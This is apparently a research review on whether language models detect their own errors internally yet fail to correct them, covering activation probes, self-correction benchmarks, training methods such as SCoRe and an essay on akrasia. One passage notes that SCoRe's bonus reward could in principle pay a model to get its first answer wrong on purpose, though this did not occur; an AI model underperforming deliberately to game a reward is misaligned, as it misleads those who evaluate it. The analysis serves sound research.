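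In one task, the prompt assigns "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with filler text in between, and the model has to give the first of the two words. When Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong word, a probe of its activations still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess among about 50 possible words. But only two of those words were in the prompt. If the model had wrongly repeated the second, a probe could succeed by detecting the first, even if the activations didn't mark it as the answer.

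With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the assignment near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows the model can copy a nearby word, but not that it could have used the distant one.

### Signals that do not transfer between tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They found the signal is strongest at the words that make the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for two of the models.

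| Signal | Mistral-7B: trivia | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Llama-3-8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict when asked | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest score the model gave to a token of its answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

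The best probes detected errors much better than the models' own verdicts did, so the models contained information about their errors that their verdicts did not reflect. However, a probe could partly predict errors from the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. There was no error to detect yet, so the signal must have reflected how likely the model was to answer correctly.

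Probes trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on another, but rarely higher than the token scores in the second row, which need no training. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues also counted a reversed signal as a success, which makes transfer look better than it would be in practice. They conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness rather than a general one.

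In a further test, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated highest. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. Because the probe chose among answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the gain. For some kinds of question, the probe beat other ways of choosing an answer by 30 to 40 points, but these included questions the model usually got wrong, where a majority vote is bound to fail.

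### Hidden error awareness

Yuan and colleagues extended this work to step-by-step reasoning in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their headline AUROC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B, which also scored 0.956 on 200 new problems. They report results on new problems for only four other models, ranging from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.85 for a small reasoning model. The 72B model's 0.977 comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which they also used to choose the layer. Such scores can be too high, as with the 1.5B model, whose score fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems.

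When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87. In one problem, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to find the total for a week. It multiplies the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gives the solution a 0.93 chance of being wrong. The ratings separated right from wrong solutions better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.67, but the probe did far better.

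A probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that the model knows from the start whether its reasoning will succeed. This score should not be compared with the 0.95, because it comes from a different set of 89 solutions, on which a probe of the full solution scored only 0.80. A classifier that counted the words in the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call the gap between 0.79 and 0.59 concealment, but the comparison is unequal because the activations at the first step also reflect the question, which the word-count classifier did not have as input.

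### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the model's answers in four ways. The first was steering, or changing activations while the model writes. They treated the probe's weights as an "error direction" and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations. The second was to sample several solutions and keep the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. The third was to ask the model to review its solution. The fourth was activation patching, or copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt, either fully or as a blend. The table shows accuracy in percent.

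| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, over five strengths | 53 → 47 to 56 | 60 → 60 to 64 |
| Best of 12 by probe, compared with a random pick | 56 → 62 | 72 → 70 |
| Best of 12 by majority vote, compared with a random pick | 56 → 75 | 72 → 75 |
| Review every solution | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Review only solutions that are really wrong | 60 → 61 | 70 → 71 |
| Patching, full replacement | 65 → 35 | 33 → 33 |
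| Patching, equal blend | 65 → 0 | 33 → 7 |
| Subtracting the error direction, on the patching problems | 65 → 61 to 65 | 33 → 47 |

They conclude that the signal indicates an error but does not cause the model to correct it. Most of these results have other explanations.

The review test provides little evidence about the signal. Even when the true labels determined which solutions to review, making detection perfect, the two models fixed only about 1 in 40 and 1 in 30 of their errors, so the obstacle was repair. The models were also not told that their answers were wrong, only to correct any errors they found. Fresh attempts would have worked better, since at least one of three sampled solutions from the smaller model was right on 73% of problems.

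Steering tests whether the signal causes errors, not whether the model uses it to notice them. If a model uses a signal to notice its mistakes, removing the signal should make it miss more of them rather than reason better. Subtracting Phan and colleagues' critique vector had this effect.

The equal blend ruined the output, but this doesn't show that the error signal is unused. Patching changes everything in the activations, not just the error signal, and averaging the activations from two solutions may produce a state the model never reaches in normal use. Replacing the activations completely did less damage than blending them, which fits this explanation.

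A model can still answer correctly after its activations are changed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a method that rotates a single activation state for each question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The method led to the right answer more often than the reasoning from which the researchers had derived the rotation.

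Subtracting the error direction also raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on the patching problems. The published percentages fit a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems. A test that small can't show whether or not the signal is causal.

### Error or difficulty

The probe did not choose well among 12 solutions to the same problem, although a correct one was available in 88% of cases for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. It may mostly detect whether a problem is hard, which would help it compare solutions to different problems but not solutions to the same one.

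Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions scored higher by 0.55 standard deviations. The effect was 0.63 in the 7B model, 0.69 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in the 14B model. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of size d corresponds to an AUROC of

Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. By this formula, the 3B model's AUROC within a problem is about 0.65, far below 0.95, and the 14B model's is about 0.54, close to chance. The reasoning model's effect ran in the wrong direction, though it was not statistically significant. Each estimate is based on only 13 to 24 problems, so the signal may be somewhat stronger or weaker than this.

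Some evidence counts against the difficulty explanation. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that probes of the question alone predicted accuracy on trivia but stayed near chance on GSM8K. Difficulty may vary too little among GSM8K's school problems to predict accuracy, whereas MATH-500, which Yuan and colleagues used, ranges from routine exercises to competition problems.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for problem difficulty by giving small Qwen and Llama models the same arithmetic problem twice, once with a correct earlier step and once with a planted mistake, such as a result ten times too large. Probes told the two versions apart with an AUROC above 0.98. Among problems with a planted mistake, however, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

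When difficulty is held constant, a probe can detect a planted mistake almost perfectly without predicting failure, and a probe trained to predict failure loses much of its accuracy. Better labels might help. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) continued partial traces many times and trained probes on the share of continuations that reached the right answer. That share can change as the reasoning goes wrong, while the difficulty of the problem stays the same.

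### Two figures on different scales

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about unused knowledge in a clinical study, *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 described a hazard that required action. The model flagged 65 of those 144, or 45.1%. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtract the first percentage from the second and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

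The subtraction is not valid because the two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks messages across all cut-offs, and guessing scores 50%. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards found at a single cut-off, and a model could reach 100% by flagging everything. A detector with a high cut-off can rank messages almost perfectly and still flag fewer than half of the hazards.

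The probe's accuracy across all the messages was 96%, and the model's was 70%, which includes the 216 of 256 harmless messages it correctly passed. Part of the 26-point gap comes from the scoring. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%.

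The probe may not have measured knowledge of hazards either. It already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the wording alone may have been enough to classify most cases. A physician had written half of the messages, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards. A rule that labeled every physician-written message hazardous would be right 80% of the time, more often than the model.

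Basu and colleagues then tried four steering methods. Steering medical concepts in a second model, Steerling-8B, recovered 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had found, which was no better than steering random concepts. Another method changed no outputs. The other two had some success at high strength. The best one pushed activations towards those of correctly flagged cases, recovering 19 of 79 missed hazards and losing 4 of the 65 already found.

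At half that strength, the same method produced a net gain of 10 flagged hazards, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The direction therefore seems to affect what the model writes, possibly by making it more likely to flag any message. The comparison of methods cannot rule this out because it does not count false alarms on harmless messages.

### Passing the signal back to the model

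Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had more success in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* by telling the model where its error might be. They first had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and probed its activations just before the answer. The probes identified the first digit of both the model's answer and the correct one with over 90% accuracy, even though half of the model's answers were wrong.

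Probes could read the two numbers at an early layer but could read the correct sum accurately only much later. Sun and colleagues infer that the model had computed partial, noisy information about the correct sum, rather than the probe having learned to do the addition itself.

An error detector trained on plain additions was then used to check steps in school maths solutions. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and kept all 22 right ones. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected only 16 and made one right step wrong.

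The study shows that information inside a model can help correct its errors. It does not show that the model would have used the information unaided, because a separate program read the activations and the model received the result in a prompt. The study also didn't test how many errors the model would have fixed if simply asked to redo each step.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained probes to predict whether a model needed a calculator or search engine. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Making the model follow the probe's prediction cut wrong decisions about whether to use a tool by 35% to 77%. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% of cases.

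Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the original errors arose between knowing and acting. But they define what the model knows as whatever the probe predicts, so if the probe is accurate, most errors will by definition count as arising between knowing and acting.

### Evidence that models use their confidence

Experiments that change activations and measure the effect on a judgement or decision give stronger evidence that a model uses the signal. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose the most likely token, so random resampling can't explain the gain.

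The researchers probed the model's activations at the line break after its answer, before the model reads the request for a verdict. The probe predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. The probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer predicted this no better than chance (0.48). When the researchers corrupted the model's information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break restored its ability to detect errors. This is causal evidence that the model uses the signal when it judges its answer.

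The error signal is less strongly linked to repair. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but it wrote its verdict first, which may have prompted the changes. Its changes succeeded at roughly the same rate (28% to 40%) whatever the verdict. The probe only weakly predicted which changes would succeed (0.61), though the model's stated confidence and word probabilities did not predict this at all.

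A model can also act on doubt by declining to answer, which does not require knowing the right answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 questions it had answered confidently, subtracted the average for 25 it had answered less confidently, and used the difference to steer the model. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

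This is a large causal effect, but it may not work entirely through confidence. The researchers counted an answer as confident when its probability was well above that of abstaining, so their steering may have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

A second result avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before offering the option to abstain. When GPT-4o was 10 percentage points more confident in its answer, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain later. Question difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the answer probabilities. These results are correlations, but together with the steering results they are good evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer.

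That confidence can still predict errors poorly. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. In Gemma, a probe applied just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The probe's estimate of correctness did not help predict when Gemma would abstain beyond what the two measures of confidence already predicted.

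## Getting models to act on their own checks through prompts and training

If a model has information about an error but does not act on it, a different prompt or more training might change that. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for such cases by putting the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one version of Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with the answer 3 and lets the model continue, but it stops there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model objects in a new reply and gives 2.

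Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

Success means reaching the right final answer. Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training. The test set had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models' success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply. It does not mean that they left 64.5% of errors uncorrected. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

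| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The models could reach most of the right answers, since they did so when the user made the error. But they may have solved the problem again without recognising the error. The two versions also differ in more than who made the mistake. On the trivial questions, the planted reply is already complete, so the model can stop there, whereas a user's message requires a response. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

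Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot show how many right answers "Wait" would overturn. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested a similar cue on both right and wrong answers. Versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 500 maths problems many times, then answered again with an added sentence that began with "Wait" and called for reconsideration. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers, about 23% of the wrong ones, and made 23,500 answers wrong, about 23% of the right ones.

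The second pass did better than resampling, which would on average break as many answers as it fixed. But it was no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one to a wrong one. It raised accuracy because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 18 percentage points.

### Correction words in the training data

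Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. In five common datasets of such examples, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets of traces from reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 correction words. Reasoning traces are much longer, so the difference per word is smaller.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On school maths, its success after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its success after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for part of the reduction. Over 98% of the traces were about subjects other than maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than more maths.

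The model's activations also differ depending on whose turn contains the error. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it from the activations at the end of an error in Llama's own reply. This raised success on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works differently.

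*The Self-Correction Illusion* reports a similar effect on explicit corrections. Copying a wrong claim from a model's reasoning into a message from the user, a tool or a memory store raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items in each. But the copied claim appeared twice and in a message of its own, so repetition may account for some of the effect. Models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and copying the claim did not improve their final answers.

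Reasoning models mostly lack the blind spot, and in Tsui's tests theirs was small and sometimes negative. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a long reasoning trace, succeeded on 56.7% of items, and on 90.2% when "Wait" was added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8% without it. One exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces. It had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

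### Planted errors and a model's own

Planted errors, like those in Phan and colleagues' study, may be easier to fix than a model's own. A later version of Tsui's paper therefore used wrong solutions that three small models had produced themselves, but presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this bound is uncertain, because a fresh attempt at the same questions would also get some right, and the test did not include one for comparison. These models left about nine in ten natural errors uncorrected when the errors were moved into the user's message. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% reflects the test's design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

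*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a more natural setting. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered them, and the first model continued from the altered text without being told of the change. In a second version, the altered beginning came from a different model. The table shows percentage accuracy on school maths.

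| Model | No planted error | Error in its own beginning | Error in another model's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models. The two ordinary models with 70 billion or more parameters recovered in a substantial share of cases, so recovery does not depend entirely on reasoning training. Who had written the beginning made little difference, except for QwQ. Silver and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual checks.

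They also warn that the planted errors may be easy to spot. In one example, the question gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continues with 1.5, then points out that the question gives 1.2 and corrects itself. A model can catch an error like this by rereading the question, but rereading doesn't help when the model has misunderstood the question.

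A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without stating a correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classified how models continued after such errors and found that they corrected the error in 27% of cases, silently bypassed it in 45% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. An AI judge helped with this classification. Fixed rules alone gave 18%, 39% and 43%, so the split depends heavily on the classification method.

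### Why imitating corrections teaches so little

The simplest way to train self-correction is to collect examples of good corrections and teach the model to reproduce them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried two methods of doing this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems. One method, STaR, used the model's own successful revisions, and the other paired its wrong answers with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stays right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

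| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

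Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation fails. The first is distribution shift, which means that the errors in the training examples differ from the ones the trained model makes. As training on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

The second reason is that the model can learn to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The model trained on pairs and unchanged right answers is an extreme case, since its second pass didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

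### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on the errors it is currently making, but it doesn't automatically avoid the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct second answers, its first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, the model can earn the same reward by improving a bad first answer or by repeating a good one.

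SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it fixes an error, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it leaves an error in place, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

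When α is above 1, the formula gives a higher total reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by getting its first answer wrong. That did not happen on the maths problems, where first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

On maths, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these results. SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, since the share of answers that changed from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2.

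SCoRe taught more actual repair in programming. On the HumanEval tasks, another Gemini model trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% to 64.6% when it revised its answers, fixing 15.2% of all programs and breaking 3.0%. The contrast with imitation is also clearest in programming. The model trained on pairs repaired faulty programs written by PaLM 2 nearly as well as the SCoRe model (59.8% against 60.6%), but it lost 1.8 points when revising its own programs, while the SCoRe model gained 12.2.

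SCoRe also outperformed majority voting when both generated the same number of answers. Voting over 32 separate maths solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one raised it by 10.5.

### Catching a mistake and repeating it

Imitation might work better if the planted errors closely resembled the model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

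Compared with training on clean solutions, this improved multiplication by less than 5 points. Sudoku improved by about 10 points in two models and not at all in the third.

Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after an error and let the models continue. On multiplication, the Qwen model flagged a mistake after every planted error and corrected 99% of them. After natural errors, made by a copy of the model trained on clean solutions, it flagged a mistake 78% of the time and corrected only 40% of the errors. The flagging rate fell even further on sudoku, from 94% for planted errors to 8% for natural ones.

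In 38 of every 100 natural multiplication errors, then, the model said it had made a mistake but did not fix it. It often repeated the same wrong step, though Wu and colleagues give two accounts of how often that are hard to reconcile. They say in one place that models almost always repeat the step in such cases, and in another that Qwen repeated it in 25% of its failures to correct, which would be about 15 of every 100 errors.

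This is a direct example of a model identifying an error and leaving it in place, but saying that there was an error may not reflect much judgement. This is because the model was trained to use a fixed phrase, and the scoring did not count how often it used that phrase after correct steps.

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between planted and natural errors. Their planted errors were close to the real ones, since 10,000 samples reproduced 95% to 99% of the natural multiplication errors exactly. They argue that the model must also learn the contexts in which it makes these errors. Another explanation is that natural errors occur at steps the model cannot do reliably. If its most likely answer to a step was wrong the first time, it may well give the same answer again.

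Wu and colleagues conclude that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own errors. They did not run reinforcement learning on these tasks, so the comparison relies on other studies.

### Training a model to judge instead of solve

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correctly judging its own answers, whereas SCoRe rewards correct answers. Unlike consistency fine-tuning, their method uses an answer key. It also balances correct and incorrect answers in each batch, so a model gains nothing by accepting every answer.

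Researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models either only to solve maths problems or only to judge their solutions. The table shows, in percent, the models' average accuracy at solving problems on six benchmarks and their accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
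|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues describe an asymmetry between judging and solving. Models trained to judge solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. But training to solve did little to improve the smallest model's judgement and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse. The largest model was a partial exception, since training to solve improved its judgement almost as much as training to judge did.

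A simple explanation is that judging a maths answer often requires solving the problem, so a model that practises judging also practises solving, but it can practise solving without deciding whether an answer is correct.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best on average for the smallest and largest models, raising solving accuracy to 22.7% and 40.3% respectively. The model trained to judge also recovered more often from errors planted in its reasoning. This suggests that its better judgement affected what it wrote, though the earlier objection to planted errors applies here too.

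### Corrections before an error is visible

Reasoning models also correct themselves without a separate request. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, distinguish reactive corrections within a reasoning trace, which follow a visible problem such as a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive ones, in which the model questions a step before any problem is visible.

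Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find traces that went wrong, changed course and reached the right answer. Six standard models each produced 10 to 44 such traces, under 1% of their runs, and nearly all the corrections were reactive. Four reasoning models each produced 622 to 755, and 22% to 35% of their corrections were proactive.

On average, only 24.4% of proactive doubts arose when the reasoning was wrong. Such low precision could do great damage in a revision test, because the model might replace many right answers. Within a reasoning trace, though, a false alarm can do little more than add text, as long as the model rechecks the step and keeps it.

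Kim and colleagues tested whether stated doubt helps by cutting off two standard models' failed attempts, inserting a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", and letting the models continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then succeeded. When they cut attempts off near the end and let the models continue without the phrase, almost none succeeded. Like the test of "Wait", this one included only failed attempts, so it does not show how often the phrase would spoil a correct one.

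They also trained models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Solutions that express no doubt probably also contain less checking, so the drop may come from the reduced checking rather than the absence of expressed doubt.

Kim and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that uncertainty cannot influence a model's later text until the model puts it into words. Later steps in a transformer can use activations from earlier ones, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, an unstated signal affected whether Gemma rejected its answer.

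d'Aliberti and Ribeiro are more sceptical about spontaneous corrections. They examined over a million traces, mostly from a small Qwen model during reinforcement learning, and found a change of strategy in 6.3%. On maths, the small model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. Harder problems explain much of this gap, which shrank to about 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem. The rest may arise because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

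The two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only changes that led to a right answer, so their counts do not give a success rate. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted changes of strategy, whether or not they led to a right answer, but not small repairs that kept the same strategy. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some training methods produced many corrections but low accuracy. The number of corrections alone is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability to correct itself.

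### Reasoning models in late 2026

Current reasoning models can correct their own reasoning, and they routinely revise a solution before answering. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models could not yet do this. Even R1, from early 2025, recovered from most planted errors on school maths. Separate revision can also help current models, as it did Gemini in Stav and colleagues' tests. The newest models are also good at spotting faults in questions, as Yang and Wang showed with engineering problems.

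The older conclusion still fits many small models without reasoning training. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) tested four such models and found that they seldom noticed their errors while reasoning, but changed course when the experimenters inserted expressions of doubt. The study identifies monitoring as the main obstacle, but the models were also poor at repair, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when they knew where the error was.

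A separate review may add little once a strong model has finished reasoning. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues also tested a much larger model and found, provisionally, that large models make too few useful changes on review for better selection to help. This fits Stav and colleagues' suggestion that strong models correct themselves during the first attempt.

Current reasoning models can still find a solution and then abandon it, as some did in *TuringSpace*. The planted-error test is hard to run on many of the strongest models because most closed systems do not let outsiders write the beginning of a reply.

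## Whether the results show divided belief, weakness of will or neither

The claim that a model knows better than to keep an answer it has rejected assumes that the model has beliefs and that one of them failed to guide its output. Such a conflict can be interpreted in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What is happening in the model | What to expect if it is right |
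|---|---|---|
| No single belief | Two prompts produce two behaviours with nothing in common behind them | Answers to one prompt are a poor guide to answers to another |
| Fragmented belief | Information is available for some purposes and not for others | The conflict depends on the kind of request, and the right cue removes it |
| Akrasia | The model judges against its conclusion or action and persists | The conflict survives when the judgement and the conclusion are active together |
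| Noise | The model is undecided and its output varies by chance | The conflict shrinks where the model's judgement is firm |

### Acting against a judgement and believing against one

"Akrasia" is the Greek term for weakness of will. Hookway's *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic virtue* gives the example of a smoker who decides to go on smoking while sincerely accepting that it would be best to stop. This is practical akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement about what to do. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while believing that one is not justified in believing it. An example is a juror who remains convinced that a defendant is guilty while accepting that the evidence does not support this.

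Few of the tests in earlier sections check for divided belief or weakness of will. OLMo-3 may show practical akrasia when it judges that Dana should enter 38 minutes but then enters 29. But most tests measure whether a model considers its answer correct, not whether it considers the answer justified. A model that gives an answer and then calls it false has contradicted itself, which is a different fault from the juror's, because the juror does not think that the defendant is innocent.

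Both kinds of akrasia also require the agent to have the judgement in mind when acting. A smoker who lights up because she has forgotten her resolution is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. A model's judgement of its output in a separate session therefore can't establish akrasia, though a reply in which the model states a fault and then leaves it unfixed might.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Socrates and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that akrasia, or weakness of will, is impossible because nobody can do one thing while fully judging that they ought to do another. On that view, a model that states an objection and carries on never fully judged that it should do otherwise. This is plausible for the small models that learned to write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then often left the mistake in place.

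### Conflicts that random variation does not explain

If the gap between judging and acting were only noise, it should shrink when researchers keep only the scenarios on which the model's judgement is firm. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by asking OLMo-3 each judgement question in four wordings. The measure was the extra probability the model gave to the wrong option when acting rather than judging, minus the same difference without the incentive.

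The incentive had an effect of 5.4 percentage points across all the selected scenarios. The effect was 6.3 points where most of the wordings led to the same judgement about whether the wrong option was right, and 7.9 points (95% interval 2.9 to 12.8) where all four led to the same choice. It grew because the model gave the wrong option less probability in its firmer judgements, while its probability of acting on that option hardly changed. A coarser measure, which counts only the model's majority choices, was inconclusive at the strictest level of agreement because only 43 scenarios remained.

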